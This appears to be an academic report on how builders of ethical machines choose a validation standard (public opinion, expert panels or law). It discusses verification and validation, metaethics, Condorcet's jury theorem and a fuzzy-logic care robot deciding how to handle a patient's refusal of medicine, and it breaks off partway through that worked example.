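# Folk morality, expert judgement and law as standards for validating machine ethics

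## What a validation referent is and where one can come from

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account when making decisions. A standard example is a care robot that brings a competent adult patient her medicine and, when she refuses it, has to choose between asking again and accepting her answer. If the robot accepts, its engineers can confirm that it registered the refusal and followed the rules they wrote, but they still won't know whether accepting was right. To find out, they have to compare the robot's choice with a standard outside the robot, called the validation referent. This could be what most people would think right, what an experienced nurse or a moral philosopher would advise, or what the law on consent to treatment requires.

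A validation referent is the body of judgements, rules or data with which engineers compare a model's behaviour to decide whether the model is fit for its purpose. Builders of ethical machines take their referents from folk morality (the moral judgements of people with no special training in ethics or in the machine's domain), expert judgement and law. These sources can conflict, so a robot that passes against one may fail against another.

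### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In verification, they check that they have built a system correctly, meaning that it has no structural faults and matches its specification. In validation, they check that the system does what it should in its intended use. *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, gives the contrast as two questions borrowed from Balci: is the model coded right, and is the right model coded?

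Dyoub and Lisi's (2025) *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* applies verification and validation to moral decisions. Their machine decides by if-then rules, and they verify it by searching the rules for four structural errors. A set of rules is incomplete if one rule needs a condition that no other rule can supply, or reaches a conclusion that leads nowhere. It is inconsistent if the same circumstances yield contradictory conclusions, circular if the rules lead back to where they began, and redundant if one rule repeats another or falls wholly within it. An engineer can find all four without holding any view about ethics. A robot whose rules required it to overrule every refusal and force the medicine on the patient might pass this check.

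For Dyoub and Lisi, validation concerns semantic errors, which cannot be detected from the rules alone. A model is semantically incomplete when it lacks rules or considerations that its users need. It is semantically incorrect when its output differs from the referent's for the same input. Both definitions assume that someone has already settled what the users need and what the right output is.

The definition of validation that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2009, reproduced in the Huntsville slides, ties validation to "the intended uses of the model". A referent can therefore be judged only for a particular use. Nurses' verdicts about late doses may be a good standard for a medication robot but useless for a car. The slides also list a further step, accreditation, in which a responsible authority certifies a model as acceptable for a specific purpose, and they class this as a management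 decision rather than a technical process. Machine ethics involves the same step, though builders seldom name it. Comparing a system with a referent produces a list of mismatches, and someone still has to decide how many, and which ones, are tolerable.

By these definitions, much of what is called validation in machine ethics is closer to verification. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan observe in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that researchers have tended to ask how well a machine implements a particular moral theory. A test of this kind can show, for example, that a hospital robot follows Kantian ethics faithfully. Judging whether the ward needs a Kantian robot requires a referent from outside the theory.

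### Where the term comes from

The word "referent" came to machine ethics from military modelling and simulation. In a glossary published by the engineering association NAFEMS, an entry from the Modeling & Simulation Coordination Office, a US defence body, defines accuracy as conformity to "a true value, standard or referent". Engineers can measure the true value for many parts of a simulation, for example by firing a shell and recording where it lands. But simulated battles also include people, and no instrument can measure how a submarine's officers would respond to a contact they had never met before.

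A human behaviour representation is the part of a simulation that stands in for people, such as an air traffic controller, a helicopter crew or a command staff. According to *Validation of Human Behavior Representations* (Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues, 2002), validating one takes three kinds of information: criteria, which come from the users' requirements; a description of what the simulation can do; and a referent, which comes from the best available knowledge of the thing simulated. The paper lists several sources of that knowledge. One was laboratory experiments on human subjects, but their results were often inconsistent across studies. Another was observations of people performing real tasks, which few modellers had used. The psychological and sociological literature was large, but it contained so many unresolved disputes that a validator had to side with one school of thought, sometimes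 on little more than intuition. Subject matter experts, people with experience of the job, were by a wide margin the most common source "despite their inherent problems".

Harmon and colleagues report that experts had often praised a quirk in a simulated soldier as distinctly human when it was a programming error. One expert could declare a model valid and the next declare it invalid, most easily where nobody had written down what the model was for. Before a large exercise called STOW-97, the validators of one simulation, ModSAF, had no stated performance requirements, so they compared its simulated forces with reality itself, and any model falls short of reality. Harmon and colleagues also warn against using a human being who does the same job as the referent. Nobody knows everything about that person, and the comparison tempts people to expect the model to perform exactly like the person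 instead of like an abstraction of the person. The proposal that a care robot should simply act as a good nurse would relies on much the same kind of referent.

In *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, Campbell and Bolton (2005) reported wide agreement that modellers must validate models of human behaviour before using them in military simulations, but much less agreement on what evidence would count. Twenty years later, a Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for test engineers still describes the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations as critical from a system's conception to its operation.

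Dyoub and Lisi took their approach, including the idea of a referent, from this literature on modelling human behaviour, but their goal is different. A military modeller wants simulated soldiers to act as real soldiers do, mistakes included where the purpose calls for them, while the builder of a care robot wants it to act as it *should*. Records of what nurses do when patients refuse medicine would be a very good referent for a simulated nurse. They are at best indirect evidence of how a care robot should act, since nurses are sometimes tired, rushed or wrong.

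### Giraffes, chairs and moral facts

The fullest treatment of the problem in machine ethics is *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Zurich. They start from the idea that we can evaluate most artifacts by asking whether they fulfil their function. A good thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops below the threshold, and anyone with a thermometer can check whether it does. Moral machines have functions too, such as looking after the elderly or estimating the risk that an offender will reoffend, but it is hard to say what counts as performing them in a morally appropriate way.

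They contrast this with image labelling, where a photograph either shows a giraffe or doesn't, and that fact settles whether the label is correct. Philosophers dispute whether there are any objective moral facts that could settle a verdict about the care robot in the same way. If there aren't, a mismatch between a machine and its referent shows only that the two differ, and it takes a further argument to show that the machine is the one at fault. If there are moral facts, the difficulty is finding them. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that even people who firmly believe in moral facts admit that working out what is permissible is much harder than spotting a giraffe. People also mislabel photographs, but someone can usually look again at the picture or the animal.

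They add that it isn't even evident what kinds of consideration should guide the choice of a standard. Two teams could validate the same robot, one against public opinion and the other against a panel of ethicists, and get different results. To decide which team chose the better standard, they would need a further standard for comparing the two, and they could disagree about that as well.

According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, this should worry builders less than it might seem to. In many domains real dilemmas seldom arise, and the public and experts largely agree about what decent conduct is. On this view the problem is mostly philosophical, at least as long as builders keep their machines to mundane settings. Dennis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They complain that researchers have been drawn to dilemmas such as the case of Hal, a diabetic who will die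 unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes her insulin. People who think about deploying machines mostly want to know something more basic, such as whether a car will drive safely or whether a household robot will drop its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs.

This seems right as far as it goes. A test of basic competence needs no theory of moral facts, and all three sources would presumably lead to the same verdict about the child on the stairs. But the reassurance holds only if builders can tell in advance which settings are mundane, and everyday cases can be contested too. Patients on any ward turn down pills, for example, and reasonable people differ over how hard anyone should press them. Agreement on the easy cases also doesn't help much in choosing a referent, because the choice matters only where the candidates disagree.

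Dennis and colleagues think the difficulty remains. They call for a shared set of test cases like the ones that drove progress in other parts of AI, but concede that such a set is harder to make for machine ethics because people agree less often on what is right than on what a chair is. They suggest that a benchmark might have to record a range of acceptable outcomes for each case instead of a single correct one.

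### Three sources

Tolmeijer and colleagues sort the standards against which builders test their machines into three groups, which they label non-experts, experts and laws.

If folk morality is the benchmark, builders gather verdicts from ordinary people and score the machine by how well it matches them. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, moral opinion varies between cultures and can divide a single country about evenly, as abortion and euthanasia do in the United States. Second, even where nearly everyone agrees, they may all be mistaken, as people across large parts of the world were when they accepted slavery a century and a half ago. There is also no complete record of folk morality to work from, so someone has to decide whose values to include (standing), how to obtain them (measurement) and how to combine them into one verdict (aggregation).

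A builder who distrusts majorities may turn to experts. In this part of the survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues mean experts in normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act. A trained ethicist should at least be able to notice when a popular opinion rests on a confusion or serves the interests of those who hold it. But ethicists are deeply divided on some fundamental questions, and some philosophers doubt that moral expertise exists.

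Tolmeijer and colleagues call law a second-best solution. It is already written down, and it has an authority that opinion polls and seminars lack. But it leaves out most of everyday morality. Lying, for example, is legal in most contexts, yet people would be outraged to find that a supposedly moral machine deceived them all the time. Law therefore works better as a set of limits than as a complete guide, and it works best in domains that have detailed rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention the laws of war and the code of ethics for engineers. The second is a professional code, not a statute, so in this report a legal standard means either a binding rule of law or a professional code with comparable authority, as long as it serves as a test of conduct.

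Whichever source the builders pick, they also have to ask the right question. Dennis and colleagues distinguish a machine that will act from one that advises a person who will act, and they note that a machine may have to act differently from a person in the same situation in order to act rightly. A survey that asks the public, or a panel of nurses, what a *nurse* should do about a refused dose therefore yields a referent for nurses. It might also apply to robots, but someone would have to show that it does.

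### Tests, proofs and examples

Builders use a referent only when they test their machine, that is, when they compare its outputs with some ground truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues found two other ways builders support their claims.

Formal proof is one option. A model checker is a program that checks whether all of a machine's possible behaviour satisfies a given specification. A logical proof, done by hand or with a theorem-proving program, shows that if certain premises hold then the system does what it should. Either can give more certainty than any finite set of test cases. But as Tolmeijer and colleagues say, the method requires a correct and widely accepted specification to exist beforehand. This leaves the problem of where the standard comes from, because someone wrote the specification and drew its content from common opinion, an expert, a law or the programmer's own sense of what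 is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore want some check of how a system behaves in different cases even where there is a proof of its internal consistency.

The other way is informal. The builders show what the machine does in one or more scenarios, or they report that its results look reasonable, which is called face validity. The scenarios can't cover every situation, and when authors call their results reasonable, they often leave the standard unclear. The referent for face validity is arguably the authors' own moral sense, which they haven't written down or checked against anyone else's. Tolmeijer and colleagues think informal evaluation may be defensible because moral machines are so hard to evaluate, particularly in papers that mainly aim to build theory.

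### What builders had used

To survey the field, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors. They ended with 49 papers, none later than 2018, describing 48 machines. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. According to the survey's summary, about half of the rest used tests and about half proofs.

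The entries in its classification table are a little less even than that: sixteen fall under tests and ten or so under proofs, with one system under both. Among the sixteen, a count by source gives seven systems that builders tested against non-experts, six against experts and four against laws. (These add up to seventeen because Reed and colleagues, who built a military system, asked both experts and non-experts.)

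The numbers are small, and the categories are imprecise. Two of the four systems under "laws" are robots that follow rules modelled on Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from fiction and are not binding. That leaves at most two systems based on actual law. The table lists McLaren's program for engineering ethics under "experts", although McLaren built it from the engineers' code of ethics and from cases adjudicated under that code. Tolmeijer and colleagues also cite the program when they give the code as an example of a legal standard. Reclassifying it would leave five systems under "experts". One can safely conclude from the table that no source had become the default by 2018.

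This is hard to reconcile with a remark by Dyoub and Lisi, who list the same three sources in 2025 and call domain experts "the most common source", but give no count or citation for the claim. Practice may have shifted after 2018, where the survey stops. The remark may instead derive from a paper they cite by Harmon and colleagues, which said nearly the same thing about subject matter experts in military simulation. It would then be a true statement about simulated soldiers that was carried over to machine ethics. Either way, the survey's table does not support it, since non-experts are slightly more common than all kinds of expert combined.

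Experts can be ethicists or domain experts. An ethicist is trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics. A domain expert, such as a nurse or a military lawyer, has professional experience of the field where the machine will work. Tolmeijer and colleagues mean ethicists when they introduce experts as a source, while Dyoub and Lisi mean domain experts. The six systems in the table are a mixture. GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson, passes its test if it answers as an ethicist would, while other entries in the same group concern engineering, medicine and the military. So fewer than six of the systems have a referent from domain experts, but the table doesn't show exactly how many.

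Domain experts and ethicists know different things. A nurse knows what tends to follow a missed dose, how often a patient who refuses at eight o'clock has consented by nine, and which patients say no to everything. An ethicist may know none of this, but is better placed to notice that the reason for pressing this patient would also justify pressing one whose refusal everybody respects. They are unlikely to always agree. Tolmeijer and colleagues seem to want both kinds of knowledge. They recommend that future work combine ethical theory with the ethics that domain experts accept, and they ask for sets of test cases whose answers domain experts agree on. Dyoub and Lisi allow ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and the people who will use the machine to contribute to the guidelines it follows, but they validate it against a referent that comes from domain experts.

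## Philosophical arguments for and against each source

Suppose the care robot accepts the patient's refusal, and the public, a panel of ethicists and the law on consent all approve. Each approval gives the builders something different. Public approval shows that the people who will live with the robot can accept what it does. That is valuable in its own right because, as Dennis and colleagues note, people are likely to ostracize a machine that ignores their norms, and then it can't do its job. The ethicists can explain why this refusal counts and what would have to change for it not to count. And if the law permits the robot to accept, the builders can point out that they didn't invent the standard, which came from a procedure that binds the patient, the hospital and the builders.

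None of this proves that accepting the refusal was right. People sometimes tolerate bad conduct, careful reasoners sometimes reach bad conclusions, and legitimate legislatures can pass bad laws. Each source therefore needs an extra premise to get from what it shows to what the robot should do, and most of the philosophical dispute is about these premises.

### What a referent is evidence of

The premise the builders need depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists hold that a claim such as "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks about it. For a realist, a referent is evidence about the moral facts, and it can be reliable or unreliable. When the robot and the ethicists disagree, either could be mistaken. Nobody can check a referent against those facts directly, so a realist has to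 look for indirect signs of reliability, such as whether the judges contradict themselves or stand to gain from their answer.

On one simple form of relativism, an act is wrong if it violates the standards of the relevant society. A good survey of that society is then more than testimony, because the attitudes it records are part of what makes the answer right. The survey can still mislead if the sample is skewed or if people misapply their own standards when they are tired. Many constructivists take a position in between, holding that the right answer is the one people would agree on under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and free from threats. Agreement matters on this view too, but a few thousand people responding to scenarios on their phones may be far from meeting those conditions.

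On some other views, a referent can't show that a machine's moral claims are true. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes two of them. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims are closer to exclamations than to statements that can be true or false, so a referent could only record attitudes. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no objective values to make them true. An error theorist could still want a robot that patients can tolerate, but wouldn't call its behaviour morally correct.

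Builders can start work before settling these arguments, but they have to be consistent. A team hasn't chosen a standard if it treats a poll as decisive when the robot passes and as the fallible opinion of laypeople when the robot fails.

### From what people think to what a machine should do

The standard objection to using public judgement is that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is". In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) adopt a modest version from the philosopher Daniel Singer, which holds that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is a report about people, so it doesn't by itself establish the moral claim "Lying is unethical". Likewise, if four out of five respondents think the robot should ask the patient a second time, the builders still need a normative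 premise to conclude that it should.

An obvious premise to add is that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they ask what justifies the premise, and a survey can't provide that justification.

If popular approval were enough to validate a machine's ethics, a machine for catching escaped slaves could have passed with a high score in a society where most people approved of slavery. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes a similar point about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and was repeating their abuse within a day. Olson argues that a system that gets its moral beliefs wholly from other people's judgements is right only by luck, because it would have the opposite beliefs if it had learned from different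 people.

The best reply, I think many defenders of public judgement would say, is to weaken the premise.

Slavery is a counterexample to the claim that whatever most people approve of is right, but it may well be consistent with the weaker claim that people's considered judgements are *some* evidence of what is right. A builder who accepts the weaker claim can ask when that evidence is good. Opinion in slave societies was bad evidence because many of those whose opinions counted profited from slavery, and the people it harmed most had no say. The weaker claim is still normative, so it doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought", but most people who argue about ethics already rely on something like it.

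For some questions, the public is also the best possible source. Olson separates moral norms from conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting. Nobody can work out the dress code from first principles, and the only evidence for it is what other people expect. Much of a care robot's conduct is also a matter of convention. How it should address an elderly patient, or how long it should wait at the door, depends largely on what patients and families consider polite.

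Kim and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to take the principles from ethical theory and use observation only for the facts. Their machine follows action plans of the form "if these facts hold, do A". From each principle they derive a test proposition, a factual statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. If the principle forbids interfering with a choice that a person has made freely and with understanding, the test proposition for pressing the patient would concern whether she understood what she was refusing. Data about how patients think and talk could help to settle that. This approach avoids deriving an "ought" from public opinion, but someone still has to choose the principles, and Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend the ones they picked.

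Olson's proposal to give learning systems a foundation of moral first principles faces the same difficulty. A critic could object that "because the engineers encoded it" is no better a justification than "because people on Twitter said it". Olson takes this objection seriously but answers it only in part, by asking for principles abstract enough to depend little on any one society's outlook.

The verdict reached by adding opinions up can also depend on the rule for combining them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) consider a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is an important historical document. Removing it scores a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing history. Leaving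 it up scores a minus on protecting children, a plus for the picture's public domain status and a plus for its historical importance. If the system counts pluses, leaving it up wins by two to one. If it requires at least two pluses, only leaving it up is permissible, and if a single minus is enough for a veto, neither option is.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that a builder who asks the public to do this weighing still makes a moral choice, because the builder must choose a rule for combining people's answers, and that rule can determine the outcome. No neutral rule is available. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

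Some decisions perhaps shouldn't be put to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves certain matters to the individual concerned. Their example is a phone that hides nude images because its owner objects to them, whatever other users think. The refused medicine seems an even clearer example. If a competent adult has the right to refuse a pill, what several thousand strangers think she should have done is irrelevant. Researchers could at most ask them whether people in general should have that right.

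### Moral expertise and deference

One argument for moral expertise is that if moral thinking can be done well or badly, training and time probably make a difference. Moral questions often depend on arguments, and people can learn to spot bad ones. Ethicists know the standard objections to a position and have had years to think about problems that most people face once.

Sceptics doubt that this amounts to knowing the right answer more often. We trust weather forecasters because we can see whether it rained, but we have no comparable way to check an ethicist's record. Ethicists also build their theories partly from common moral judgements and abandon theories that conflict too much with them. On this view, laypeople already have the moral judgements, and the ethicist's skill is in organising them. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to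 bias and irrelevant factors as laypeople were.

Even if moral experts exist, it is a separate question whether anyone should defer to them. It is sensible to believe a chemist who says that a mushroom is poisonous. But something seems wrong when a person believes that eating meat is immoral *only* because an ethicist said so, and can't give any other reason. One explanation is that we want people to understand why an act is wrong as well as to avoid it, and testimony doesn't pass on that understanding.

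Moral realists need to explain why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd. If there are moral facts, and some people are better at finding them, it should make sense to take their word, as we take an expert's word on which mushrooms are safe to eat. Realists can answer that deference looks unwise because moral experts are hard to identify. If so, the problem is practical, and better evidence about who the experts are could in principle solve it.

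It is unclear how far the worry about understanding applies to validation. Builders can consult a panel without basing their whole moral character on its advice, and most people don't consider a hospital morally defective for asking an ethics committee for guidance. It would be objectionable if the panel gave verdicts without reasons and the builders scored them as correct because of who gave them. If the experts publish their reasons, the nurses, patients and builders can examine them and don't have to rely solely on the panel's authority.

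A panel's verdict also usually mixes moral and factual judgements, and deferring to the panel is much less controversial on the factual part. If a nurse says that skipping one dose of a drug is harmless, the robot's builders can take her word for it. But if she concludes that the robot should therefore let the matter drop, she is also judging how much the patient's choice matters. A referent that records only the final verdict can't show which part of it rests on nursing experience.

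### Authority from a legitimate procedure

The argument for law is that people need common rules even when they disagree. People on the same ward will differ about how hard a robot may press a patient, and many will still differ after hearing one another out. If a fair procedure gave everyone a say, bound the winners as well as the losers, and left the losers free to campaign for repeal, then even those who voted against the rule have a reason to follow it, whether or not it is the best possible rule. Builders who replaced it with their own moral views would be claiming a power over patients that nobody gave them.

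Baum and Slavkovik similarly think there may be principled reasons to let particular people block or shape a decision in shared systems such as medical triage tools. These reasons can come from an institutional role, as with a doctor's judgement, or from democratic legitimacy, as with a veto for a representative of the people affected.

The objection to using law as a standard is that a lawful act can be wrong. Slavery was legal in many of the places where people accepted it. Psychologists test whether people can distinguish what is allowed from what is right, and Olson proposes adapting their test for machines. They describe an act and ask whether it would be OK if an authority said it was. Permission can change the answer for breaking a dress code, but it shouldn't for hitting someone. Olson cites research on moral development, associated with Elliot Turiel, in which even young children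 could tell the two apart. If an authority's permission can't make hitting acceptable, legal permission can't make every lawful act acceptable either.

Defenders of legitimate authority have a good answer to the example of slavery. The people whom slavery laws bound most heavily had no part in making them, so those laws never had the authority that the argument describes. But a fair procedure can also produce an unjust law, for instance when a majority votes against the interests of a small minority. Defenders must then make the more limited claim that citizens have reason to comply with some unjust laws while they work to change them, but not with laws that are too unjust. That seems plausible, but the law itself can't determine how unjust is too unjust. Anyone who uses law as a referent therefore needs at least a little moral judgement from another source, if only to recognise the laws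 that a machine shouldn't follow.

In other cases the law does settle what is right. There is no moral reason to prefer driving on the left to driving on the right, but once a country has a rule, someone who ignores it endangers people. Olson mentions this as a convention that can become a moral norm because people have moral reasons to coordinate. A hospital's rule about who signs for a dose may be similar. Several arrangements would have worked before the rule existed, but a robot that follows a different one afterwards causes confusion.

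Professional codes have a weaker claim to authority than statutes in one respect, because a profession usually writes its own code and the patients and clients it affects may have had no vote. A legislature can back the code with its own authority by requiring members of the profession to follow it. Otherwise the code binds people mainly because they joined the profession, which gives nurses and engineers a reason to comply but does not obviously give patients a reason to accept the result. Neither codes nor statutes cover most everyday conduct, so legitimate authority can support only part of what a care robot does.

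### Three judges and a large crowd

Builders who rely on the public or on a panel often assume that more judges give a better standard. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability of voting correctly and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one member is right does not affect the chance that another is.

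If three judges are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than a single judge. With 101 such judges, this probability rises to about 0.98.

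If each judge is right with probability only 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority does worse than a single judge. With 101 judges, the majority is right only about one time in fifty. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust the majority in the slavery case. If a prejudice makes most people more likely to be wrong than right about some question, a larger survey is more likely to produce the wrong answer.

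The builders cannot tell from the vote alone whether the voters are reliable. They would expect a 95 to 5 split if each person had a 95 per cent chance of being right, and also if each had a 5 per cent chance. They need an independent reason to think that people are good at this kind of question.

The theorem also isn't neutral in the metaethical dispute. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, points out that its main metaphysical assumption is that one of the alternatives is objectively correct. A realist can use the theorem directly, but a constructivist who thinks that a fair vote makes a rule binding needs a different argument for counting votes, because they aren't using the vote to detect a correct answer. The same is true of someone who defends the law because its procedure was fair.

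Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose two thirds of the cases in a test set are straightforward, and each judge is right about them with probability 0.8. The remaining third mislead everyone, for instance because the wording hides the fact that the patient is confused, and each judge is right about those with probability 0.2. Each judge still averages 0.6, but a majority of three is now right with probability about 0.632, instead of 0.648 if their errors were independent. Adding people soon stops helping, because a very large crowd gets nearly all the straightforward cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at two thirds.

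This example illustrates a problem that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) raise in a working paper, also called *Jury Theorems*. They argue that voters' independence and competence, the two premises of most such theorems, are in fundamental tension. The judges in the example are competent on average across all the cases, but their errors tend to occur in the same ones. Their errors are independent within the misleading cases, but there the judges aren't competent. Later theorists have changed the premises and reached less optimistic conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some of their results imply that the best group is fairly small, or that even an enormous group can be wrong.

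Members of a crowd may share errors for different reasons than members of an expert panel. Survey respondents read the same wording and may have grown up with the same prejudices, so a builder should vary the questions and recruit from several populations before adding more respondents. Experts may have had the same teachers or work under the same hospital policy. If three ethicists all follow a senior colleague, their verdicts should count as one.

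Discussion can make experts more accurate even though it reduces their independence. If three independent judges are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.648. If they instead discuss the case and agree on an answer that is right with probability 0.7, they do better despite losing their independence entirely. They do worse if the most confident of them is wrong and persuades the others. A panel could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording private verdicts first and discussing them afterwards, which would also show how much the discussion changed.

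### Whether a moral benchmark can have a ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni think it is impossible to benchmark ethics. They describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric for scoring a model's performance on a task. A benchmark makes sense only if there is a ground truth to compare the model's answers with. Benchmarking how ethical a model is therefore presupposes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Researchers who publish ethics scores have assumed this contested position, often without noticing.

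Philosophers construct moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between principles or intuitions. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a case designed to have no right answer can't be used to test whether a machine got it right. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. A car that scored well against those choices would have matched the players' average opinion. Commercial incentives are another problem. If the right thing for a car to do were to swerve and kill its passenger, customers might prefer a car that always protected the passenger, giving the manufacturer an incentive to call that car ethical.

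LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if moral facts exist, any dataset will miss rare situations because the world contains indefinitely many. An unfamiliar position can at worst cause a chess program to lose a game, but an unfamiliar moral situation may lead a machine to hurt someone.

These arguments don't show that validating machine ethics is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni say that their point isn't whether moral realism is true. If realism is merely contested, builders can't take a ground truth for granted, but there may still be one. If realism is false, relativists and constructivists can still say that some answers are better than others by the standards of a society or of a suitable agreement. The argument from rare situations applies to any finite test, including tests of car brakes, which engineers don't usually conclude are incoherent. The argument is a good reason to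 limit claims of validity to an intended use and to monitor the machine after deployment.

Their complaint about labels does seem right. They propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because it is then natural to ask which values a system has and whose they are. Others can check a builder's report that a robot agrees with 90 per cent of surveyed nurses in one country, but not a report that it is "90 per cent ethical".

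Choosing a moral theory wouldn't supply the missing data either. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers have well-established datasets describing people's moral views, but no shared resource that sets out what a given theory requires in different contexts and what would count as applying it correctly. Each benchmark therefore has its own set of norms, which makes the results hard to compare.

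In reply, Dennis and colleagues suggest recording a range of acceptable outcomes for each case. For the refused medicine, the range might include accepting the refusal, asking once more and calling a nurse, but exclude using force and hiding the pill in the patient's food. People who disagree about which of the first three is best may well agree that the last two are unacceptable. Someone still has to decide where the range ends, so this doesn't refute LaCroix and Luccioni. But the referent only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, rather than identify a single correct answer, and the builders can state whose judgement set the limits.

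A machine could stay inside a wide range by accident, so Dennis and colleagues suggest also evaluating the reasons it gives. They observe that many people won't accept that a machine reasons ethically if it can't explain why its choice is right, however often it chooses correctly. A critic who knows the reasons can also disagree with a choice but accept that the machine made it competently, using a different ordering of values. When every option is bad, the reasons show which considerations the machine would sacrifice.

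*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does part of this by scoring verdicts and reasons separately. In one group of items, people judge whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, then choose the main reason for their judgement from a list that includes "impossible to fulfil" and "irrelevant". Separating the two would also matter on the ward. One robot might accept a refusal because the patient is competent, and another because arguing would delay the next round. They would probably respond differently if a confused patient refused. However, the paper's comparison only shows whether a model's expressed reasons resemble people's. A builder who wants to know whether those reasons are good also needs a standard for judging reasons.

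Some well-founded machines may also be poor at giving reasons. Dennis and colleagues mention systems built on the laws of war, which forbid attacks on cultural heritage without necessarily tracing the ban to a more basic moral value. Such a system could cite the rule but give no further justification. Whether that is enough presumably depends on why the builders chose law. If they chose it for its authority, the rule itself is the relevant reason.

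Finally, some authors hold that a machine shouldn't be allowed to act on its own where there is no consensus about the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that declining to act is itself a moral choice. On the ward, for example, a robot that leaves the room whenever people would disagree about a refusal has in effect accepted the refusal. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that declining to act gives up whatever good the machine could have done, as self-driving cars might by preventing accidents. It also does nothing to encourage the discussion that might resolve the disagreement.

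## A worked validation: the care robot and the patient who refuses medicine

Dyoub and Lisi demonstrate their method on the case of a patient who refuses medicine, which they adapted from MedEthEx, an early program that gives advice on medical ethics. Their robot can accept the patient's decision, try again later or try again now. The demonstration is small enough to redo by hand, and redoing it shows that the expert standard is internally inconsistent, which Dyoub and Lisi don't mention.

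They describe the dilemma as a conflict between duties of biomedical ethics. Respect for autonomy favours leaving the patient alone, while beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) may favour finding out why she refuses. But the robot estimates the risk of physical harm to the patient and presses her harder when the risk is higher. Its rules don't weigh the duties against one another.

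### Degrees of truth and certainty factors

An ordinary rule such as "if the patient is severely ill, ask again" needs a cut-off, and a patient just below it gets quite different treatment from one just above. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, replaces the cut-off with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose engineers rate illness from 0 to 10 and decide that a score of 5 or less isn't severe at all, 7 or more is fully severe, and the degree rises evenly in between. A patient who scores 6 is then severely ill to degree 0.5. The 0.5 measures how well the word "severe" fits her. It isn't a probability, since her doctors may know exactly how ill she is.

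A certainty factor also lies between 0 and 1, but it describes a rule, not a patient. It measures how strongly the people who made the rule believe that its conclusion follows from its conditions.

To apply a rule, engineers take the lowest degree among conditions joined by "and", or the highest among conditions joined by "or", and multiply it by the rule's certainty factor. For example, if two conditions joined by "and" hold to degrees 0.6 and 0.9, and the factor is 0.5, the conclusion holds to degree 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If that conclusion is a condition of another rule, they multiply again by that rule's factor, so a long chain of rules tends to produce a weak conclusion even when each rule is fairly certain.

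### The robot's rules

The robot has two inputs, the severity of the patient's illness and her mental or psychological condition, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Three rules turn these into a level of risk, and three more turn the risk into an action. Together they cover every combination:

| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average mental condition | Bad mental condition |
|---|---|---|---|
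| Low | Low risk: accept | Low risk: accept | Low risk: accept |
| Medium | Low risk: accept | Medium risk: try again later | High risk: try again now |
| High | Medium risk: try again later | High risk: try again now | High risk: try again now |

The rules for low, medium and high risk have certainty factors of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 respectively. The rules that lead from each level of risk to an action have the same three factors.

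To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi split them into twelve simple ones and draw these as a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars for the rules that connect them. They trace the paths through the diagram and find no structural errors.

Some features of the table are still surprising. The robot never accepts a severely ill patient's refusal, however clear her mind is, but it always accepts a refusal from a mildly ill patient in a bad mental condition. It also has no input for how often the patient has already refused, so if her condition stays the same, the rules give the same answer after the tenth refusal as after the first.

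### The experts' version

The experts' referent, like the robot's model, is written as factors, risk levels, actions and rules with certainty factors, so engineers can compare the two item by item. This would be harder if the experts had written a page of advice.

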